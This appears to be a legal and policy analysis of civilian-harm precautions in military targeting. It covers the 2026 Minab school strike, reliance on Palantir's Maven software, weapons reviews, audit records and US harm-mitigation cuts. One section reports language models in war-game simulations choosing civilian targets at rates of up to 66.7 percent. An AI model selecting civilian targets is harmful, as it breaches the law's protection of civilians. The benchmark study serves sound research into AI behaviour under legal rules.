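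Suppose that local reports of deaths inside a building are right 60 percent of the time, and that video misses 90 percent of such deaths. If the video shows no bodies, the chance that the report is right falls only to 57 percent, so the assessor should still accept it. In an open street, where video might miss only 10 percent of deaths, the absence of bodies would reduce the chance to 13 percent. Software could easily do this calculation, but if it were trained to copy assessors' past decisions, it would learn to reject reports of deaths inside buildings.

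Administrative habits also widened the gap. Piper and colleagues matched 70 of Airwars' replies to questions from the American-led coalition with the files that the *Times* had obtained. The coalition accepted that it had caused harm in three cases and rejected the other 67. In 37 of the 70, Airwars had supplied exactly the information the coalition requested. Assessors closed at least 18 cases before the answer arrived, and the files contain no sign that they reopened them. They closed another 15 because the reports did not break down the deaths by neighbourhood. A database could easily reopen a case whenever new evidence arrives. An automated form that rejected any report without exact coordinates would make the problem worse, because people fleeing a bombardment seldom have them.

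The military's own records are incomplete too. Staff sometimes typed strikes into the log by hand, and one official had to fly to another country to collect a copy of a video database. After an intense series of strikes in Iraq, a team of ten had to reconstruct three days of events to find out whether a coalition bomb had hit one building.

Independent counts can also be wrong, because several news reports may repeat one mistaken witness and residents cannot always tell whose aircraft dropped a bomb. Airwars expresses some of this uncertainty as a range, which was wide for Syria in 2019. Still, it is hard to explain the gap mainly by exaggeration. In credible cases where the military had not relied on an earlier ground investigation, Khan's reporting found almost twice as many deaths as the military had acknowledged. Where journalists or aid groups had already investigated on the ground,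 the military's figures roughly matched theirs.

In Gaza, investigators can also check their evidence against lists of names published by the health ministry. Airwars compared its own open-source evidence with the ministry's data in July 2024 and found the early death figures largely accurate. This is good evidence that the people listed died, but the ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, and its lists do not identify the attack that killed each person or the reason for it.

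Neither the military nor monitors can establish some facts about civilian harm. Rescuers never recovered some of the bodies at Tokhar, so even a careful visit produced only a minimum death toll. Nobody can reconstruct who was in every destroyed building in Raqqa. Monitors cannot calculate how often precautions work, because they do not see the attacks that crews called off. The military could count those attacks, but only if it kept records of them.

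### When a death is evidence of a breach

The duty to take precautions is a duty of effort, so a civilian's death does not by itself prove a breach. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* contrasts deaths that a commander expected and accepted after careful analysis with deaths caused by misidentifying a target or failing to notice civilians. A monitor at the site might find the same damage in both cases. In their study of Raqqa, RAND's researchers blamed harm to civilians on conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence, and wrote that they were not accusing anyone of violating the law of war, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

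None of the 1,311 assessments contains a finding of wrongdoing, but this is weak evidence that the attackers did everything feasible. Investigators visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two, and the unit that carried out a strike often investigated it too. The assessments were also meant mainly to establish whether civilians had been hurt. A Central Command spokesman told the *Times* that an honest mistake based on the best available information does not in itself justify discipline. The same is true in law, but someone still has to check whether better information was available.

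The military's files sometimes contain what a lawyer would need to judge whether there was a breach. For one of the headquarters in Tabqa, the intelligence file included a warning that there was "insufficient" evidence that only Islamic State used the building. The attackers therefore had a written reason to look again, and months in which to do so. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistake in Kabul. Whether that points to a breach depends on whether a better camera was available that day and what else it was being used for.

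In Mosul in 2016, a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians. According to the military's records, this was partly because the officer who approved the strike was saving more precise weapons for other imminent attacks. The choice could be lawful if those attacks put more civilians at risk, or a breach if there were enough precise weapons for every attack, including this one. A monitor could have counted the dead and photographed the cars, but would not have known that the officer had a choice of weapons.

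## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of the Iranian military. Most of the published evidence suggests that the planners believed the school building belonged to the base.

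As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published its investigation. Much of the evidence about the planning therefore comes from anonymous officials who talked to journalists and is less certain than the satellite images or the names of the dead.

### How the school stayed on the target list

The building had once been part of the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from 26 March, dates the change to between 2013 and 2016, citing satellite images and reporting by The New York Times. In those years, a fence went up between the building and the base, the watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. The site also acquired a sports field painted on the asphalt and blue and pink walls. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

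The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the American database of potential targets, still listed the building as part of the military site in 2026. Officers at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used this information to create the coordinates for the strike. According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, investigators did not yet fully understand in March how the outdated data had reached Central Command.

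*Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report on 27 June about an intelligence analyst who had noticed changes at the site years earlier. According to The Decoder, the analyst recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

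The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. It would then date from about 2019, several years after the fence went up and two years after the play area became visible, so it may have been recent enough to show a school. If so, part of the problem was that nobody compared the image with the label, and a newer image alone would not have fixed that.

On 7 July, CNN reported that senior military officials had also received messages warning that the information behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The targets went onto a strike list anyway, shortly before the war began. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the alerts were built into the software that the Pentagon uses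 to develop targets.

CNN's mid-July article *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, by Cohen, cites two sources who said that senior commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources said this directly contributed to the strike on the school. The warnings they described were about the age of the intelligence. No published account says that anyone told the commanders this building was a school.

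### Two missiles or three, and how many died

At first it was unclear whose missile had hit the school. President Trump blamed Iran, but three current and former defense officials who spoke to The Intercept (2026) disputed this. The investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base that day, and experts judged photographed fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible.

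The number of missiles is less certain. Newswav, describing satellite images, reports at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh directly on the school. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school, and Just Security also gives three. Airwars (2026), which compiled dozens of sources, says at least two. Bloomberg's September report says two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds. Two is probably the best-supported figure, because a surviving teacher and several other witnesses independently described two explosions.

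The time between the first and second strikes matters for the duty to call off an attack. The teacher put it at less than a minute, and an 11-year-old pupil put it at a few seconds. A Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved children to a prayer room and telephoned parents, and that the second missile then hit that area. Moving the children and making the calls would probably have taken longer than a minute. But the school had already begun calling parents before the strike because the war had started, so the doctor's account may combine calls from before and after the first explosion.

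Reports of the time of the strike also differ. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while the teacher remembered about 11:16. The children were at the school whichever time is correct. Many parents said they had half an hour or less between the first message that the school was closing and the strike.

The death toll changed as rescuers searched the rubble and relatives identified remains. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 percent of the bodies could not be identified at first.

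| Date of the count | Who gave it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 students |
| 1 March | Iran's education ministry | 149 students |
| 11 March | The Philadelphia Inquirer | At least 175 people |
| 9 April | Prosecutor of Minab County | 156, including 120 students and a six-month-old fetus |
| Mid-July | Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 168 children and 14 adults |
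| September | Bloomberg | More than 150, at least 123 of them children |
| 8 October | Airwars | At least 157, of whom 123 were children |

Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths in March. The Airwars figure is the most useful because it is based on victims' names, and Airwars researchers looked for independent confirmation of the names the prosecutor published. The figure is close to the prosecutor's count and well below the total that Iranian state media were still giving in July. Airwars also recorded at least 95 people wounded.

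### The unpublished investigation and the missing review

After a strike, the American military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages to establish what it hit and what it achieved. According to Cohen, analysts finished the first two stages within a week of the Minab strike and found indications that the United States was responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. As of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the agency to begin.

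CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, and one said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, the agency's third-stage assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. This history would explain a reluctance to order another assessment, but it does not prove that this was the motive.

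An American official gave CNN a different explanation. The Pentagon had assigned the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, and the official said it was meant to replace the third-stage review. On this account, the two could not run together because the investigation had to be independent of the agencies involved in the strike. This reasoning has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency would have been examining the effects of its own outdated entry. But one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead at the same time. The review would not have determined who was at fault, but it could have supplied evidence.

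The general submitted findings in April, and Central Command then kept them. The official said the delay was due to failures that went back years and needed further examination. CNN's sources objected that only a handful of officers could see the interviews with the people involved, although commanders still attacking targets in Iran could have used them to avoid the same mistake. If another old entry on the list was wrong, the officers relying on it may not have known why the Minab entry had failed.

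In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that, more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted the blame nor formally released its findings. Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Twenty-five Democratic senators also asked for a plan to prevent another such strike, Common Dreams reported. Trump told Fox News that old intelligence might have been involved, but added, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." On 20 September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) still described the internal review as unreleased.

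### Whether AI was to blame

The strike drew attention to the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, because American forces were using it throughout the campaign. Some early reports focused on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but Defense One (2026) pointed out that Claude was only one part of Maven.

On 18 March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that sources attributed the strike to people. Former military leaders said that AI mostly helped find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that planners would have chosen in advance. It had probably been on a list the United States had compiled over decades. People would also have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This account fits the evidence about the old database entry, but the former leaders were describing the normal process, not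 what happened to this entry.

According to the Ukrainian news site Focus's summary of a September Bloomberg report, officials familiar with the internal investigation blamed a combination of bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and excessive trust in Maven. Some Central Command staff had expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. None of the few remaining staff responsible for reducing civilian harm had checked the site.

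Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. Nothing published so far shows that Maven misidentified the building or put it on the list. But software that makes no error can still contribute to a mistake if people skip a check because they think the program has done it.

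It is unclear how many staff held this expectation, or where they got it. The failure lay mainly in training if nobody had told them what Maven checked, but responsibility would be wider if an official or a salesperson had told them that it would find conflicts between sources. It is also not publicly known whether Maven could read the tool that held the analyst's 2019 note. If it couldn't, it could not have found the contradiction in the note, though it might still have compared the target entry with satellite images.

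The headline "Pentagon Blames AI" overstates what Bloomberg reported, and "human error" leaves out why people might have failed to check. The two explanations are compatible. People did not update an old entry, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about its age, and some staff trusted software to catch errors that others had missed.

A more serious rival explanation came from an Al Jazeera (2026) investigation, which called the targeting of the school likely "deliberate". It was published on 3 March, before the American inquiry's preliminary findings and the reports about the analyst's note. A deliberate attack on the building is consistent with either explanation, because a missile aimed at a supposed naval building would hit it just as precisely as one aimed at a school. Later evidence favours a mistake about what the building was, but much of it comes from officials of the country that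 carried out the strike, which is one reason to publish the American inquiry.

In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, rejected the idea that AI was picking targets. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day had once taken 50 people two weeks and now took one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, planning time per strike has fallen from four hours of work to about 14 seconds. The figure covers planning and may exclude earlier verification. But a planner with 14 seconds cannot notice that an entry looks wrong and investigate it, so verification has to be finished before planning starts. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

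### What was feasible on the first day

To verify the target, the attackers could have looked at a recent satellite image, searched for the school's name online, or asked someone to recheck the entry after the warnings. None of these steps required a drone over the town or a source inside Iran.

The strongest defence is that the attackers had little time to check thousands of targets, and that the duty, as Lawfare notes, is one of diligence. A force attacked without notice might have to rely on an old list for its first response, but the United States and Israel began this war, so their planners did not have to improvise.

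A rough calculation suggests the workload was manageable. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. At 20 minutes each, checking them all would take 333 hours, or one working day for 42 people. Hard cases would take longer, but the school had a playground and its own website, so it should not have been a hard case. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs, which suggests the shortage of trained staff was real but long-standing.

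The need for surprise makes little difference here, because checking images before the war would not have alerted Iran. If time had run out, the planners could have attacked the rest of the base and left this building until someone had checked it. Under the balancing rule described earlier, the military disadvantage would have been a delay in destroying one building of uncertain value. Even the veto rule would have required the check if checking added no risk to the mission, though a commander might have argued that any delay before the first wave added some risk.

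The other precautions depended on verification. On 7 March, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked whether those responsible should have known that the school would be full before midday. An attack at night or on a day when the school was closed would have spared nearly everyone in it. Planners who thought the building was military had no reason to consider pupils when choosing the hour, although they still had to consider civilians in the surrounding streets.

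The proportionality rule failed for the same reason. As Just Security points out, an officer who believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have forecast very little civilian harm. That forecast could still have been useless even if it was calculated correctly.

A specific warning to the area might have given the school time to evacuate, but the exception for attacks that depend on surprise probably covered the opening strikes of a war. The duty to call off the attack depends on the timing. If the second missile arrived within a minute of the first, both were already in flight, and nobody could have assessed the first impact in time. Just Security considers it a separate concern if the force programmed several missiles to hit the school without reassessing the target between them. Once the force decided to send them seconds apart, it could no longer use what it learned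 from the first.

### A breach of the law, or a war crime

Human Rights Watch concluded on 12 March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war. Its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said in the organisation's statement that the attack "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Just Security's analysis takes a similar view of the precautions. The site was fixed and its civilian use was visible in unclassified images, so the analysis describes reliance on years-old data as "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to do everything feasible.

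According to the analysis, the strike also violated distinction on its face, because the school was not a military objective. The American good-faith standard may lead to the same result, because it also requires the belief that the target was a military objective to be reasonable. A belief based on an old, unchecked entry is hard to call reasonable, especially if the commanders had been told to check it.

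The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes attacking civilian objects a war crime only if the attack is intentional. The United States has not joined the treaty, but many of its allies have. Just Security argues that a targeting error falls well short of this standard if nobody involved knew that the building was a school, even if they were grossly negligent.

Just Security also considered whether commanders could be responsible for failing to act on information about a violation, and thought this unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building. CNN's report on the bypassed warnings, published more than three months later, makes the commanders look more careless, but a general message that a list needs checking is not a specific warning that one building on it is a school. A prosecutor would want to know the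 exact wording of the alert for the Minab entry.

The more realistic charge is dereliction of duty under American military law. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently or wilfully failed to perform it, but would not have to prove any intention to hit a school. If identifiable officers received alerts to recheck the target, those alerts would be evidence that they knew what they had to do. The offence applies only to uniformed personnel, not to civilian officials or contractors. It would also be difficult to use if responsibility was spread so widely that no one person had the job of updating the entry.

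### Which rule would have stopped the missile

Several of the rules described earlier for verifying a target might have saved the school, but they would have done so in different ways.

| Rule in an automated procedure | Would it have stopped the strike? | How it could still have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hold any target whose last observation is too old | Probably | One of the earlier reviews might have counted as a new observation |
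| Hold any building without current evidence of military use | Very probably | Someone might have counted activity at the base next door |
| Hold any target if another record contradicts its entry | Yes, if the search included the 2019 note | The tool with the note had no link to the target database |
| Search public maps and websites for protected sites | Very probably | The search might have missed the school's Persian name or exact location |
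| Check the no-strike list | Only if the school was on it | A list can contain the same outdated information as the target database |

The second rule looks like the best safeguard because it would not have depended on anyone discovering that the building was a school. The software would have required recent evidence that the building itself, and not just the compound around it, was serving the Iranian military. The only support was an inherited label, so the software would have put the target on hold. The public search is a useful addition because it would have produced a specific reason to stop.

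A sensor on the missile would have been a weaker safeguard, because matching its image to a stored picture would only have confirmed that this was the intended building. The preschool children in the yard might have triggered a rule to abort if unexpected people appeared, but people are also expected at a naval base.

But the Pentagon already had something close to the first rule. Its software reportedly warned commanders that the intelligence was old, and they went ahead with the strike. A better rule would have failed in the same way if it had only produced another warning that a commander could dismiss.

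Suppose 300 of 1,000 proposed targets have not been checked for ten years. If 2 percent of military buildings switch to civilian use each year, about 55 of the 300 are now civilian. Checking all 300 at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. With a button that dismisses every warning at once, a commander in a hurry can skip the checks and send all 55 civilian buildings forward. If the commander has to open each file and write a reason, at five minutes each, dismissing the warnings takes 25 hours. That is still quicker than checking, but someone has to open every file and may notice a sign of civilian use, such as a playground.

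A stricter procedure could block release until a second officer, outside the chain of command for the strike, had seen a current image. This would probably have stopped the Minab strike, unless the second officer was under the same pressure to produce targets. Senior commanders could also order staff to change the age limit or turn the rule off, and software cannot prevent that if they control its settings.

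Brian Hudson argued in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the Pentagon also lacks a rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would have come too late for the children in Minab, but it might have protected people near other outdated targets, since American forces struck thousands more targets after 28 February.

A commander would find it much harder to dismiss a message with the school's name and a photograph of its playground than a warning that a record is old. The specific message would also change the commander's legal position. Overriding a general warning about old data may be negligent, but a commander who overrides a message identifying a primary school, without finding evidence against it, can no longer plausibly claim to have been mistaken about the building.

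## Testing the procedure before use and auditing it afterwards

After the Minab strike, the Pentagon could write a rule that holds back strikes on any target without recent evidence of military use. Before the next war, someone would have to test whether the software applies the rule correctly, and afterwards check how often commanders overrode it. Additional Protocol I requires a weapons review, but Article 57 does not require an attacker to record its precautions, so later checks depend largely on each state's policy.

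### What a weapons review has to establish

Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not prescribe how to conduct this weapons review, and states do not have to publish the results. The United States, which has not joined the treaty, reviews its weapons under its own policy.

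A reviewer can mostly rely on a rifle's design, because its bullets behave in much the same way everywhere, but the behaviour of an autonomous weapon with a trained classifier depends on its training images and on where a force uses it. The reviewer therefore has to attach conditions to any approval, such as that the weapon attacks only military radars, operates in open country in daylight, and searches for no more than an hour. The commander must be able to tell whether a planned attack meets these conditions.

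Each condition needs enough tests of its own. Suppose the weapon encounters 3,000 civilian vehicles in desert trials and mistakes none of them for a radar. The reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate there is below about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the trials included only 30 civilian vehicles in towns, again with no mistakes, the same calculation gives a limit of about 10 percent. In a town with 200 passing vehicles, the tests could not rule out 20 mistaken strikes, even though a summary could accurately report no mistakes in 3,030 trials.

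Article 57 requires more than recognising targets, so a thorough reviewer would also test the system with an outdated database entry, two contradictory records and a person who walks into view just before impact. In each case, the reviewer would check whether the system holds, requests help or continues.

A classifier's earlier test results may not hold after retraining. For example, if developers retrain a classifier that confused lorries with missile launchers, the new version may make different mistakes.

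| Vehicles mistaken for launchers | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries, out of 900 | 18 | 4 |
| Ambulances, out of 100 | 1 | 8 |
| Total error rate | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The new version makes fewer mistakes overall but misidentified eight times as many ambulances. A reviewer who saw only the totals would approve it.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy required tests after software changes to make sure that critical safety features had not got worse. A full legal review after every update would be slow, and the delay could keep an older, worse version in use. A workable compromise would be to repeat all the old tests automatically and send the new version back to the lawyers if it does worse on any kind of civilian object. The lawyers should also review the weapon again if a force wants to use it in a new place, even if the software hasn't changed.

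Developers should not have access to the test images, because a classifier trained on them could pass without having improved. Repeated testing does not work for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, since nobody has tested the version that carries out the attack.

It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision-support software, though using such software is arguably a new method of warfare. If a state treats it as an ordinary office program, it may get no legal review, even though a wrong label can still lead to a building being destroyed. A new target database can also change what the software proposes without any change to the program itself.

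### Two tests of language models

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers because they answer in words and can appear to reason about the law. Researchers have published two benchmarks of how these models handle targeting rules, one using simulated decisions and the other using multiple-choice questions.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for countries in simulated crises. The models chose from a fixed catalogue of actions over many turns. Drinkall ran 90 simulations in three regions and measured how often the models chose civilian or dual-use targets. Each strike also had a simulated casualty value, modelled on the limits American planners once applied.

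All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

The strikes on civilian objects are the clearest result, since they breach the rule of distinction. The increase in casualties is harder to interpret, because a planner might lawfully accept more incidental harm as the stakes of a war rise.

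Drinkall does not claim to predict how military systems would behave. The models were standard commercial or open versions, and all three are now old. Scale AI built its Defense LLaMA by fine-tuning a LLaMA 3 model for military planning, and that fine-tuning could make its choices better or worse. If Drinkall divided the simulations equally, each model was run only 30 times. A rate of 17 percent in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of about 6 to 35 percent. Still, the difference between LLaMA and Gemini supports Drinkall's argument that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal risk.

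In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested language models' knowledge of the rules directly. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to write questions from clauses in American documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. People then checked that the source supported the correct answer. The benchmark has 519 questions across twelve categories. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33 percent. The published scores for 20 models range from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Even the stronger models did less well on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

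In one question, an attack would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian casualties make an attack unlawful and that civilians killed incidentally have no protection. A model can answer correctly without making the hard judgments of whether 15 casualties are excessive and which precautions are feasible. Another question, about the financial disclosure forms of generals and admirals, has nothing to do with targeting.

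GPT-4o was joint first in this test, but it also chose civilian targets in Drinkall's simulations. Different versions or instructions may explain part of the difference, but a model that does well on a test of the rules evidently may not follow them through a long series of decisions. A model that scores 95 percent might misjudge far fewer than one target in 20 if the target file is complete, and far more if the file contains an outdated label.

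Johns and colleagues count every refusal as a failure. This makes sense for questions about what a rule says, since a model that will not explain how to treat detainees is of little use to a soldier. But when a model assesses a target, the best answer is often that there is not enough information, and the benchmark does not include that answer as an option.

A more informative test would use pairs of invented target files that differ in one legally relevant fact. One file might contain a three-day-old image of a depot and the other an 11-year-old one. The model should request a new image only for the second file. The testers need both files because a model that always requested a new image would get the second one right without using the date. If the model handled 90 of 100 pairs correctly, the testers would have evidence about verification in particular and could look for what the ten failures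 had in common.

### The records an auditor would need

Even a procedure that passed every test might fail in a particular attack. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to reconstruct the information available to the software and the people at the time.

| Record | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| Sources, and the date when someone last observed the target | Whether the evidence was too old, or several sources were copies of one |
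| Weapons, hours and targets that the planners considered | Whether they overlooked a less harmful option |
| Estimates of harm and success for each option | Whether the choice was reasonable on the figures available |
| Warnings on the screen, and who saw them | What the commander knew or should have known |
| Overrides, with a name and a reason | Who accepted the risk, and why |
| Versions of the software, its settings and its databases | Whether the same input leads to the same proposal again |
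| Available drones and weapons, and other requests for them | Whether another check or a smaller weapon was feasible |
| Rejected proposals and cancelled attacks | How often the precautions work |

Developers may replace a program several times before an investigation begins. If the force keeps the old version and its inputs, investigators can rerun the decision and change one thing at a time. They might find that the program would have put the target on hold if the file had contained the true date of the image. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the force also has to log the answer the user saw. A record of the software used could have shown whether AI helped choose the target in the 2024 strike that killed a student in Iraq.

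The name should be that of the officer who approved the attack, not just a user account. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical protocols can establish that an AI agent was authorised to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

An invented case shows how such records would help with the question of feasibility. A force bombs a warehouse at 14:00 and kills six people who were sheltering there. The commander says that getting a fresh image first was not feasible. Without a log, investigators have little more than the commander's word. With one, they find that:

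- the latest image was nine days old;
- the enemy had used the warehouse for four months and showed no sign of leaving;
- a drone ten minutes away had been without a task since 13:15;
- the software displayed a warning about the old image at 13:20;
- the commander dismissed the warning after three seconds and gave the reason as "time-sensitive".

The drone might still have been short of fuel, or clouds might have hidden the warehouse. Investigators can check these explanations against the maintenance and weather records. If neither explanation holds, the claim that a new image was not feasible looks very weak.

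The same records could clear a commander. If the log showed that every drone within reach was protecting a convoy of ambulances, the commander's claim that none could be spared would be much more convincing. No log can settle how much risk to the mission a commander must accept to spare civilians, but the argument would then be about whether a short delay was worth the risk, and the answer could guide the next commander.

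### Comparing estimates with what happened

A force can also use a log of its estimates to measure how wrong they were. Suppose it carries out 200 attacks and later establishes how many civilians died in each. It then groups the attacks by the estimate for the option it chose.

| Estimated deaths per attack | Attacks | Deaths predicted | Deaths found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 15 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 44 |
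| 5 | 10 | 50 | 30 |
| All attacks | 200 | 105 | 134 |

In the attacks that planners considered almost harmless, the force killed four times as many civilians as it predicted. These attacks account for nearly half of all the deaths, and commanders probably approved them with the least discussion. Across all attacks, the force killed 28 percent more civilians than predicted, which might seem tolerable for such uncertain forecasts. The force would need to look at the low-estimate attacks individually. If one of them caused 45 of their 60 deaths because of explosives in the building, the force should improve its checks for stored explosives before it adjusts all its low estimates.

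Death estimates for the chosen options will tend to be too low, even if the program's estimates across all options are right on average. Suppose each of three options would kill two people, and the program independently estimates one, two or three deaths for each, with equal probability. It recommends the option with the lowest estimate, which averages 1.33, so the attacks kill 50 percent more people than it predicts. Comparing more options makes the gap larger. The force should correct its forecasts using the results of attacks it carried out, rather than compare fewer options, since an extra option may be safer.

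The correction depends on the accuracy of the later findings. If all 60 deaths in the first row happened indoors and assessors relied on aerial video that misses nine out of ten such deaths, they would find six. The prediction of 15 would then look too high, and software trained on the comparison would lower its forecasts.

Ground investigations of a random sample would avoid much of this. If investigators visited 30 of the 150 sites and found 12 deaths, the force could estimate that about 60 people had died in all 150 attacks, though with a wide margin of error. If they visited only the sites that somebody had complained about, they would miss attacks that left nobody able to complain. In enemy territory, where the force can't send investigators, it would have to rely more on independent monitors.

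### The American system for assessing harm

The United States built much of the machinery for such checks before cutting it back. Congress ordered the Pentagon in 2018 to adopt a policy on civilian casualties. In August 2022, after critical press reports about air strikes, the Pentagon released an action plan with 133 actions under 11 objectives. The policy itself followed in December 2023, as the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 3000.17, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). It sets out a process for reports of civilian harm:

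1. A civilian harm assessment cell at the regional command collects reports from inside and outside the military, and looks for the date, time and place of each incident.
2. In an initial review, staff compare the report with American operations. They have to search widely enough in time and distance to include every operation that could have caused the harm.
3. If they find a possible match, they assess whether the operation "more likely than not" caused the harm.
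4. The command can order a formal investigation if questions remain or if there may have been misconduct.

Several provisions address failures in the older assessments. Assessors must not have taken part in the attack, they do not need images to conclude that civilians died, and they can give a range when the number is uncertain. They must also reopen a case if new information could change the result. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) explains that the department had never had a standard procedure for all its forces. Regional commands also had to publish reports at least quarterly, with some exceptions.

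The instruction is less useful for auditing precautions. Its minimum data include the date, place, weapon, target, units involved and assessed harm. Commands may add the estimate of harm made before the attack, the age of the intelligence and the software version, but they don't have to. An auditor with only the minimum data could see how many people the military thought it had killed, but not how many it had expected to kill. The assessors also don't decide whether an attack was lawful.

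A study for the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence concluded that large wars may require assessments of overall civilian harm instead of incident-by-incident reviews. This is realistic for thousands of strikes, but reviewers could not tell from a total alone which precaution had failed. Reviewing a random sample of strikes in detail would preserve some of that information.

The Army was building a database to hold all these records in a standard form. The need was clear by 2021, when the Pentagon's inspector general found that incomplete records left Central Command unable to show that its forces were following policy. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the database had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025, but that the Army had stopped funding it.

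### What remained by 2026

The inspector general's evaluators found that, by February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four. Hiring was already slow by then, and the senior steering committee had not assigned responsibility for each action until December 2024.

That February, senior officials proposed abolishing or greatly reducing the programme. The committee stopped meeting, staff left and some commands stopped work, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026. The department had not fully met any of the objectives by the end of September 2025, when the plan was due to be complete.

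| Staff working on civilian harm | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 |
| Central Command | 10 or 16 | 1 |
| Whole department | More than 160 | About a tenth of that |

The figures for the centre come from the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that defence officials confirmed in July 2026 that the centre's staffing had not changed. The department-wide figures come from Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, written by an advocate at the Center for Civilians in Conflict. It counts seven people at the centre, perhaps because it excludes the two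 of the nine who are members of the military. It also reports that Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026, while the Pentagon had estimated that the plan would need $72.8 million.

The DoD Office of Inspector General wrote that the department "may not comply" with the civilian harm policy that the law requires. The Intercept (2026) went further and described the findings as proof that the Pentagon is breaking the law. The under secretary for policy replied that the department had appointed a responsible official and that the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general rejected this answer because the law also assigns tasks to the official and the centre. Both of the report's recommendations were unresolved when it came out. According to the same article, a former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

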